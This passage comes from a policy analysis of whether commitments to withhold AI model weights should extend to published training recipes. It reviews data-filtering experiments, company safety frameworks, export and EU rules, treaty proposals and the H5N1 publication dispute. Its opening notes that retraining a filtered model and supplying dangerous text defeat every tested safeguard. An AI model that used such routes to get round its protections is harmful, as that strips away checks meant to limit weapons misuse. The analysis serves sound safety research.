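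Filtering has serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that scrambles how a model processes harmful topics, blocked this by itself, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The test measures knowledge of facts, which falls far short of the ability to make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues also chose to remove too much rather than too little, and did not try to match the best models of that size, so it is unclear how well the method works on much larger ones.

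In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report mixed results from data filtering elsewhere. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to work, but filtering out toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They find these results hard to compare, partly because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered.

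Nobody could have done the Deep Ignorance experiment with downloaded weights, because it depends on controlling the training data from the first step. However, it needed only public text, a known architecture and a modest budget, not the recipe of a strong model. O'Brien and colleagues also published the unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that others could compare them. That is fairly harmless with models this small, but a developer who did the same with a dangerous model would defeat the purpose of the filter, as would one who published the unfiltered data (case (c)).

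### Checking claims, saving money and widening access

Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filter pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they judged the result. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that without the training data and post-training methods, outsiders can't verify safety claims and can only observe what a model does. Developers who release weights rarely include that information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Olmo, which does include one, was evidently not among the sixteen.

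Sharing a recipe also spares others the cost of repeating the work. Pretraining a 7B model like Olmo's costs about $430,000, which every group that studied Olmo 3 at that size would otherwise have had to pay. Tan and colleagues credit EleutherAI and similar volunteer groups with setting off a wave of open projects, including DCLM, the dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used. But they also describe European teams that trained separate models for their own languages, splitting public computing time so finely that no project had enough to train a leading model. Good published recipes would not have prevented that, because each team wanted a different model.

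The work that a published recipe saves is the benefit hardest to separate from the risk. A recipe that spares a Finnish university the search for good data and settings spares everyone else too, including the people a commitment to withhold weights is meant to stop.

Universities and small countries gain less from the release of large models than the word "accessible" suggests. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing something from making it usable. By its estimate, running Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision requires about $300,000 worth of chips. The paper considers The Pile, EleutherAI's 1,346-gigabyte training dataset, fairly easy to store. A university can therefore often do more with open data and small models than with the weights of a very large one.

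Mozilla argues that smaller countries should own their models, because a country that holds its own weights, data and code doesn't depend on a foreign company's prices or permission. It points to a Swiss public consortium, evidently the one behind Apertus, that released its national model in full. Another of Mozilla's examples fits the case for full release less well. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them, and it controls its model partly because it doesn't share the data with everyone.

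### Would something less than full release do?

A developer worried about misuse could publish the recipe for a small model only, publish after a delay, or share the recipe with vetted researchers. The table gives a rough judgement of how much of each benefit would remain under each option.

| Benefit | Small models only | Delayed publication | Vetted researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying memorization | Mostly, though small models miss much of what larger ones memorize | Yes | Yes |
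| Tracing abilities to training text | Partly, since the results differ between models | Yes | Yes, if they get the data itself |
| Finding faults in a model in use | No, the fault belongs to that model | Poorly, since users are exposed in the meantime | Yes, if they can publish freely |
| Testing data filters | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes |
| Checking a developer's claims | No | Partly | Yes, if the developer can't choose who checks |
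| Sparing others the cost | Partly | Partly, since methods go out of date | Only for those admitted |

Small models such as Pythia and Olmicro already serve much of the research. None of the findings described here needed a model larger than Olmo 3 32B, and most came from models with 12 billion weights or fewer. These models are far smaller than any a developer has promised to withhold on safety grounds. The findings therefore strongly support publishing recipes for models this size, but give much less support for publishing the recipe of a model with dangerous abilities.

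Defenders of full release reply that small models are not always good stand-ins for larger ones. Krishnan, a researcher on an "unlearning" study that Ai2 describes, said the team looks for a model that outsiders can inspect and that is nearly as capable as the best available. Krishnan considers such studies either infeasible or irrelevant without models like that. Some evidence beyond memorization also supports the defenders. *Pythia* (2023) reports that a model's accuracy began to depend on how often a question's terms occur in the training text only after 65,000 steps, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. Olmicro's largest model has 2.7 billion. But it trained on about 17 times as much text as Pythia, so the threshold has probably moved, and Ai2 says that many abilities are already visible in its smallest model. It is unknown whether the abilities that worry people most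 can be studied in small models, and the researchers who want larger open models may be right that some of them cannot.

Delay does little harm to studies of how models learn. Eichin and colleagues were still finding new things in three-year-old models. It does more harm when the aim is to fix a model that people are using. Xiao and Aranguri published their finding about OLMo 2 after Ai2 had released Olmo 3, even though the data had been open all along, and a delay would have made it later still. Casper and colleagues do see a use for staged release, the approach OpenAI took with GPT-2.

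Vetted access already works for some of the most sensitive material. O'Brien and colleagues ran their experiment with a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents that researchers must apply to see. Vetted access becomes a problem when the developer under examination controls it. Tan and colleagues note that auditors who work through a company's online service may be monitored or cut off, and often can't tell whether they are testing the same version that customers use. Matlin, a doctoral student, says in Ai2's account that work on entirely new ways to audit models would be impossible if researchers depended on private laboratories. Vetting also tends to favour people with a track record, although newcomers could afford some of this work. Xiao and Aranguri, for example, ranked their data on a single consumer graphics card for about $10.

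Casper and colleagues make the broadest case, that openness about research, methods and evaluations is essential for managing the risks of open-weight models. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about advanced AI, so this view is not limited to people who build open models. A developer could provide this openness by publishing its filtering method, the amount of data it removed and its test results, without publishing everything needed to train the model again. Tracing a fault to its source, though, requires the training data itself. Ai2 says that work on tracing an ability through a model's whole training set has happened mostly inside large laboratories that keep their data private. Independent researchers can do that work only on fully open models until such a laboratory gives them access.

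## Do present commitments and laws cover recipes?

Most of the wording of commitments and laws in force in late 2026 concerns theft, mainly of model weights. A commitment can require a developer to protect something from theft without prohibiting its publication, or the reverse. A developer that secures its training code and then describes its best methods in a public paper has therefore not broken a commitment to prevent theft.

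Limits on publishing, where they exist, are usually indirect. Companies promise not to deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. This restricts publishing weights, because doing so is a way of deploying a model and lets users remove the safeguards. Publishing a recipe doesn't deploy a model, so the promise doesn't cover it.

### What the companies have written

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Once models reach that threshold, Anthropic thinks any leading developer should make a strong argument that its products won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether through ordinary use "or via theft of model weights". The argument doesn't have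 to cover teams that train a comparable model using the developer's published methods, so a developer could fully follow the recommendation and still publish its recipe.

Anthropic does not promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. At this threshold, it plans to maintain or improve its present protections, which include automated filters on what its models will answer. Those filters can't work on a model that people run on their own machines, so in practice the plan rules out publishing the weights, though the policy has no explicit rule against it.

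The policy mentions training methods mainly as something to redact. Among its reasons for redacting public risk reports, Anthropic lists "training methodologies" under intellectual property, alongside trade secrets, and treats public safety as a separate reason. Outside reviewers who see fuller versions may not disclose proprietary details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. These rules keep much of the recipe secret for now, but nothing in the policy would prevent Anthropic from publishing it if the commercial reasons for secrecy changed.

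Anthropic's security plans cover more of the recipe. Its early post *Frontier Model Security* called for protecting models, weights "and the research that feeds into them". Anthropic (2026) has non-binding plans on its policy page, first published in October 2024, that limit employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings used in training). In the October 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." All of these are defences against intruders and disloyal staff.

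Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is more explicit about releasing weights. It recommends a security level for each dangerous ability, using the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting model weights. A model that gives serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks should have level 2 with extra measures, and one that could replace any of Google's teams of AI researchers should have level 4. But Google may accept less if other developers protect similar models no better, or if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Google could therefore still publish the weights of a model that has crossed one of its danger thresholds.

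One passage in Google's framework comes close to addressing recipes. Google expects that when a model greatly speeds up AI research, the gain will come from models built into workflows "rather than the model alone", and it gives this as a reason not to impose the most expensive protection on the weights. The same reasoning could equally support protecting the workflows too, but Google does not draw that conclusion. The framework mentions training data only as something to check for tampering.

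OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, names part of the recipe. It lists "model weights, training data, and customer data" among the assets that OpenAI protects from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", but OpenAI can still authorize its own disclosures.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Before publishing the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of the model for harmful tasks and checked whether that copy reached the threshold. The commitment covers deploying models, so it does not require a similar check of what a capable team could build from a training paper. The wording may change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework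 in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Meta has come closest to a direct rule on release. Its February 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model at its "high" risk level until Meta had reduced the risk. Meta was publishing the weights of its main models at the time, so the rule plainly covered them. Meta has since updated the framework and said it evaluated Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, under the new version (Fortune, 2026). *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) also describes a new independent board structure for overseeing model releases.

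Most developers that publish complete recipes have no frontier safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, lists 12 developers with such policies, but not Ai2 or EleutherAI. The gap matters little while these two developers' models are far below anyone's danger thresholds.

### What they have promised jointly

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would invest in security "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made the same promise in nearly the same words. The word "unreleased" leaves each company free to decide what to release.

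In a stronger promise, companies that signed the Seoul commitments also agreed to set their own risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. They promised to be open with the public about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. A company could use that exception to keep a recipe private, but the exception does not require it to.

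Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle look at what a company publishes, but the reported terms set no limit on publication.

| Text | Protecting weights from theft | Training methods and data | Limit on publishing weights |
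|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Reasons to redact reports; separate security plans cover methods | Implied by its safeguards |
| Google, April 2026 | Yes, with levels | Checks data for tampering | Allows release if the benefits outweigh the risks |
| OpenAI, both frameworks | Yes | Protects training data from theft | Implied by its rules on deployment |
| Meta, February 2025 (since updated) | Yes, at higher risk levels | No rule on publishing them | Yes, at the "high" risk level |
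| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Companies may keep commercial secrets | Implied, if risks exceed a company's thresholds |
| White House accord, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |

None of these provisions stops a developer from publishing its own recipe, so in case (a), where the same developer holds both the weights and the recipe, a promise to withhold the weights doesn't cover the recipe. The provisions apply even less to case (b), where an outsider scales up somebody else's recipe, because the recipe's publisher may not have signed any commitment.

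### US export rules

American export controls cover technology and software as well as goods, but they no longer apply to a recipe once it is published. Under section 734.7 of the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on an open website is enough. Section 734.8 also excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish.

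An American company would generally need a licence to email unpublished training code to a Chinese firm on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that face special restrictions, but it would not need one to post the same code on the web, where anyone, including that firm, could read it.

One exception to the exclusion covers files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun. These files stay under control even when they are on the public internet. A complete training release is somewhat similar, because its code and data are ready to run on a cluster. But almost everyone who downloads Olmo 3's code wants it for ordinary purposes, and running the whole recipe still costs about $2 million in computing. A court would also probably scrutinize a rule against publishing research more closely, because the US Constitution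 protects freedom of speech.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule, usually called the AI diffusion rule, that required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models to much of the world. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Training at that scale would cost about $185 million at Ai2's rate. The rule covered weights but not training methods. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

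The rule would therefore not have affected published recipes even if it had survived. A company could not have sent its closed weights to a restricted buyer without a licence, but it could have published the instructions for making them.

### What Europe requires developers to reveal

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. The developer must also have a policy for respecting copyright, give information to companies that build on the model, and keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request.

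The Act's preamble says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and must take account of trade secrets. The summary's main purpose is to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights. It is written for a publisher who wants to know whether a developer copied its website, rather than for a rebuilder who wants to know how the developer filtered and mixed everything it copied.

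Under the AI Office's template, issued in July 2025, developers report the amount of training text in broad bands. One band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens and the Pile's 300 billion. Developers name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content (smaller companies can list fewer). They also describe in general terms how they respected copyright and removed illegal material. They don't have to publish the text, the filtering code, the exact proportions of the data sources, or any of the training settings.

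The RedPajama project gives some idea of what an outsider could do with an EU summary. Its team worked from Meta's list of data sources, which was more detailed than the EU template requires, and its 7-billion-weight model still fell short of Meta's. An EU summary would help somebody choose sources, but that is already one of the better documented parts of training. The summary would leave out nearly everything that made Olmo 3's recipe expensive to find, such as the 80 or so tests behind its mathematical data. It would also be far too thin to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

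The documentation for the AI Office must be more detailed, covering the training process, the methods and main design choices, the data and the computing power used. The Act requires officials to protect any trade secrets in this documentation. European law thus balances transparency and secrecy by giving officials the detail and the public an outline. This seems a sensible compromise for supervision, but it does little for independent researchers who need the data itself to trace a fault.

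Developers that release models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the technical documentation requirement and from the duty to inform companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They don't have to publish their training code or data, but they must still provide the public summary. A developer that published its whole recipe but withheld its weights would not qualify. The exemption therefore encourages developers to release weights but gives them no particular reason to release recipes.

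A model that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $18.5 million at Ai2's rate. Apertus 70B is below this threshold and Llama 3.1 405B is above it. Better recipes weaken such a threshold over time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched Llama 3.1 405B with pretraining compute of only a third of the threshold. In its June proposal for American legislation, Anthropic (2026) notes that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall.

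California has similar rules on a smaller scale. One law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Another requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, and lets them redact trade secrets. As in Europe, companies must describe how they manage risk but don't have to disclose what others would need to rebuild the model.

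### How one open model loosens the rules for others

Almost none of these texts cover published recipes, but recipes can still weaken the duties on weights, because some of those duties depend on how capable public models are. Google's framework lets the company lower its recommended security for a model not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection. The European code of practice, which OpenAI's framework follows, excuses a company from the code's security duties for a model less capable than one anybody can download. The abandoned American rule would also have exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones.

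Each exemption is reasonable on its own, because expensive security for a model does little good when an equivalent is freely available. But if an outsider trained a strong model from open recipes and published the weights, other developers could relax the protection of their own models of that strength without breaking any promise. Anthropic's policy is stricter in one respect. If the company relies heavily on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must explicitly approve the decision.

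So far this concern is mostly theoretical for recipes. The strongest open-weight models come from companies such as Moonshot and Xiaomi, which keep much of their recipes private. A security team deciding whether to relax its rules would compare its model with those long before it considered Olmo, whose recipe is public.

### The 2026 dispute over open weights

The public debate in 2026 was almost entirely about weights. In the July letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others argued that open models help defenders, and Amodei replied that biology is different. Neither side's case depended on whether developers should publish the data and code behind a model.

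On 10 August, Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, and Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Fortune (2026) describes the promise as a release of the model's "underlying trained parameters". According to Patience, Meta had launched the model with closed weights five days earlier.

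That promise doesn't cover the training recipe, which may be what a rival developer wants most. When Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April, it claimed that better architecture, optimization and data had let it match its older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. A rival could see the architecture from the finished weights but learn very little about how Meta chose its data or ran its training. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had already reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta wanted to keep some pieces proprietary before it released open versions. Meta, the leading American advocate of open weights, and the companies it criticises therefore both have commercial reasons to protect their recipes, which may be why neither raised the subject.

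The US government favours open models but lets companies decide whether to release them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open-source and open-weight AI, and described the decision to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan treats open-source and open-weight models together, so it doesn't distinguish publishing a recipe from publishing weights.

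The debate came closest to recipes when it turned to distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington for help against competitors that distil their models on a large scale, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). The two companies evidently accept that keeping weights private doesn't fully stop others from copying what a model can do. The same reasoning applies to a published recipe. But the companies were asking for protection from rivals who take their work, and a limit on recipes would also restrict what they could publish themselves.

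## Would coordination work better if it covered recipes?

Developers could close the gap in present commitments by promising to withhold recipes as well as weights. Whether that would help depends on what developers such as Ai2 would have to do under the promise, and on how many other ways outsiders could get a comparable model.

### Four designs

The simplest design keeps the present arrangement, in which developers withhold the weights of dangerous models and publish whatever else they like. Amodei's case for caution fits this design because it addresses weights and not recipes. Ai2 would not have to withhold anything today, since Olmo is far below anyone's danger threshold. If a future Olmo crossed one, Ai2 would have to withhold the weights and late checkpoints, but it could still publish the data, code and settings immediately.

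A second design would treat the recipe like the weights once a model passes some level of ability or compute. Developers would then publish the recipe late or leave parts out. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, come closest to proposing this. They recommend staged release for highly capable models and want developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to agree on when each component of a model is safe to release. Governments would intervene when the stakes were high enough. They use "open-sourcing" mainly to mean releasing the architecture and weights, so a rule for whole recipes extends their idea.

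The hard part is setting a threshold for which recipes to cover. Regulators can check compute easily, but a recipe doesn't fix the amount of compute, since an outsider can use it to train a larger model than its developer did. A threshold based on ability would track the danger more closely, but regulators would need to know what a well-funded team could train from the recipe, and the only reliable way to find out is to train the model. OpenAI's test before it released gpt-oss was much cheaper because the model already existed.

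The third design restricts some training research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They fear that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Article VIII also restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose training methods or greatly reduce the compute they need. Officials would classify this research as "controlled", which they would monitor, or "prohibited", which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish.

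This would be a drastic change for a fully open developer. Olmo 3 32B's pretraining took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid it. Olmo 3 7B, the largest Olmicro and the largest Pythia (about 2 × 10²² FLOP) would all need approval, and inspectors would check that their developers used only approved methods. Ai2's search for a better midtraining mix would probably count as restricted research, because it more than doubled the 7B model's maths score with very little extra compute.

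The fourth design controls chips and leaves recipes unrestricted. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such an agreement and borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. American limits on chip exports are a version imposed by one country. Ai2 could still publish everything, and a cap would affect its work only if it were low enough to limit Ai2's own training runs.

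Scher and colleagues also want the chip controls, but doubt that they would last without limits on research. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in about four years (log 100 ÷ log 3 = 4.2), and they estimate that 16 H100 chips could train it in roughly a week. Regulators would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. If people can publish freely, chip controls therefore work only for a limited period, and its length depends partly on what they publish.

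### Who gains from a published method

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to work out whom a recipe helps. Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise, so those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the work but not to discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer releases. A new scientific idea helps very capable groups that had come close to finding it. Code helps weaker groups, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. Weights help people who can't pay for training.

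Olmo 3's recipe would help a team with a few million dollars and some engineers but little experience of training language models. It would not help a lone individual, who has no cluster, or a company like Moonshot, which has its own methods. A promise to withhold weights mostly restricts people with few resources. Extending it to recipes would also restrict the middle group, which includes start-ups, universities and smaller states, and perhaps a few rich criminal organisations.

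Defenders can learn from publications too, and Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether they can act on what they learn. Software companies can usually fix a published flaw in weeks and send the fix to every user. Building owners had no such remedy in 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the master key case, because it exploits social habits such as trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications help attackers more than defenders.

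That conclusion covers only security, not the other benefits of science. Most of the examples are specific applications, such as faked speech. A general training recipe is harder to classify, because defenders have used Olmo's recipe to find and partly fix a safety fault that nobody had been looking for.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that someone else soon will. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That is the right question for an agreement among developers, but the answer is useful only if the many other developers can be persuaded to join.

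### Other routes to a comparable model

The easiest route is to download a strong model. Moonshot released the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). It also released a detailed technical report and three pieces of training software. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but CBS News reports that the company claims K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. The comparison is Moonshot's own, which is a reason for some caution.

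Running K3 privately is expensive, though far cheaper than training a similar model. At one byte per weight, plus a fifth more for working memory, it needs about 3.4 terabytes of memory, or 42 H100s. Buying the chips would cost just over $1 million at the $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues use in *Beyond Release*. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $84 an hour.

A rival can also distil a withheld model by training on answers from its public service. *You Can't Keep a Secret That Answers Questions* (Iris, 2026), a post on a small security blog, repeats Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 unauthorized accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. This is Anthropic's account of its competitors, and the post adds no evidence. If the figure is right, 16 million exchanges would be about seven times the number of worked examples that Ai2 used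 to fine-tune Olmo 3 Think. Distillation doesn't replace pretraining, but a laboratory with a strong base model could learn a lot from that many answers.

Capable developers can also match a model on their own. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had access to OpenAI's paper but not its code, data or weights. Nobody openly released an equally good model until 23 months after OpenAI's paper. The 16-month gap suggests that the public waited mainly because capable groups chose not to release their models, as happened with GPT-2.

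Methods spread through people as well. RAND points out that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while ideas about training are spread across code, documents and employees' heads, and can leak in a conversation or from a visible screen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that a spy could learn the leading laboratories' secrets at San Francisco parties. Engineers also change jobs, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

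Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* gives a rough guess that access to an AI company's private information is currently about as helpful as seeing semi-public information, including rumours, 2.5 months early. Company staff gave the writer similar answers, though nobody has done a proper survey. The guess covers only the benefit of being well informed about AI. It doesn't cover having the company's data and code, and a complete recipe could be more useful.

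Finally, commercial laboratories publish many of their methods. DeepSeek's reports are the best-known example. Moonshot published two architecture changes before K3's release, one of which saves memory and computation on long inputs. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot says that these changes, together with a sparser design and better data, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. Moonshot had not disclosed the training data or methods when it launched K3, so outsiders received only part of that gain.

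Compared with these routes, a non-profit's recipe adds little for someone who just wants a strong model. Even Ai2 relied on other developers' open-weight models for much of Olmo 3's reasoning data, so post-training knowledge passed mostly from companies to the non-profit. Olmo's recipe adds more for a newcomer who wants to learn how to train, and for someone who needs to change the pretraining data (case (c)). Companies have also used non-profits' work. Solaiman and colleagues note that The Pile contributed to Meta's LLaMA, although Meta could surely have managed without it.

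### What openness does to a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), worried more about competition among the strongest developers than about small groups of attackers. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data, so more developers end up close to the front, and the leader can't pause for long without being overtaken. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-year lead could take that time and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place. Among many close rivals, at least one would probably go ahead without the safety measure.

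Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If a leading laboratory's private knowledge is worth 2.5 months, publishing all of it would remove roughly two fifths of that lead. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that publication by the leader would matter. Publication by Ai2 would matter far less, because the leaders already know most of what is in Olmo's recipe.

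Bostrom also saw advantages in openness. It makes one small group less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI, and it lets outsiders check safety work, where developers may be most prone to fool themselves. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else, but sharing code and scientific ideas looked risky to him near the end of a race. On that view, Ai2's refusal data and EleutherAI's filtering results should be public even if a developer of the most capable models keeps its pretraining methods private.

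He considered having developers be open early on and closed later. Early openness would do little harm, because information released long before the dangerous stage would have spread by then anyway. But a developer that reserves the right to close cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of the most advanced systems. Delayed or threshold-based publication has the same weakness, since it keeps most of the research benefits of openness but loses its value as a guarantee against monopoly.

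### The H5N1 papers

Biologists have already tried to publish a finding while holding back its recipe. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely passes between them. In 2011 two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health separately made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier, who led the group in Rotterdam, sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his to *Nature*.

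In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government was to create a way for scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the rest. The board could not enforce its request, but the journals held the papers back while they waited to see how this would work.

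The plan to give the full papers only to approved readers was never carried out. A restricted version would have lost the American export exemption for published research, and nobody agreed on who would approve the readers. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers began a voluntary pause in such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions at the end of March and changed its advice, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Its members now believed that the papers would give an attacker less immediate help than they had first thought, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June,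 about ten months after submission.

The dispute suggests that asking researchers to hold back part of a paper works badly once the work is finished. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, before the board gave its advice, and reviewers already had the manuscripts. The US government drew a similar lesson and put more effort into reviewing risky experiments before funding them. For AI, this would mean deciding, before a training run starts, what to publish.

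The comparison with H5N1 is weaker in other ways. The board had to persuade two journals, and one agency had paid for both projects, whereas an AI developer can post its own files, and the strongest developers raise money privately. The sensitive part of the flu papers was also short enough to pass on in conversation, while Olmo 3's recipe includes trillions of tokens of cleaned text. A developer can withhold a dataset that size quite effectively while describing the method, so partial publication is probably more workable in AI than it was for H5N1. But the flu papers described one specific danger, and a general training recipe is useful to thousands of people for every person who would misuse it, so withholding it would do more harm.

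### Objections and replies

Nobody can recall a recipe or model weights after publication. Seger and colleagues give this as a reason to decide carefully before releasing weights. Hosting companies can spread a model within hours, and Willison (2026) counted seven providers selling access to Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. Since published recipes can't be recalled either, a new rule could cover only new ones, and it would protect only what they add to what Olmo 3, The Pile and DeepSeek's reports already disclose.

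"Recipe" is also hard to define, since a complete release and a conference talk about learning rates both contain parts of one. The MIRI draft would have a standing office decide borderline cases, as American officials already do for nuclear information. A cruder rule would cover only files that someone can run or train on, such as a particular model's data mixture, code and checkpoints, and leave ideas unrestricted. That rule would be much easier to apply, but it would exempt methods such as Muon, which any competent team can code from a paper. Such methods may account for much of the yearly gain in efficiency.

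Secrecy is harder to check than openness. A ban on publishing is fairly easy to police because everyone can see a violation, but a ban on research or on sharing methods privately is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, resident auditors, intelligence agencies and whistleblower protections. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. They concede that a handful of researchers working on a different approach with ordinary hardware could go unnoticed.

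Restrictions on publishing also threaten academic freedom. Scher and colleagues accept that limiting research is normally a bad idea, but they point to precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The government used this law in 1979 to sue a magazine, *The Progressive*, over an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. It also used arms export rules to hold back private work on encryption until 1996. These cases show that a government can restrict publication, but they are poor evidence that it does so wisely, since the encryption rules obstructed technology that people now use to bank and shop.

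The designs would restrict freedom to very different degrees. The 10²² threshold in the MIRI draft would put the models used in the Deep Ignorance filtering experiments under official monitoring, since training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. A rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would affect almost no universities, because universities don't train models like that.

The last objection is that secrecy concentrates power. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that control mainly helps companies protect a privileged position. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) adds that a laboratory can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about were never customers. That last claim is too strong, because Anthropic has banned customers' accounts over biological weapons. The argument about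 privilege is stronger. If the leading companies agreed to keep their recipes from everyone else, the agreement would be hard to tell from a cartel. To avoid that, an outside body with no stake in the market would have to set the threshold, and developers would have to keep publishing below it.

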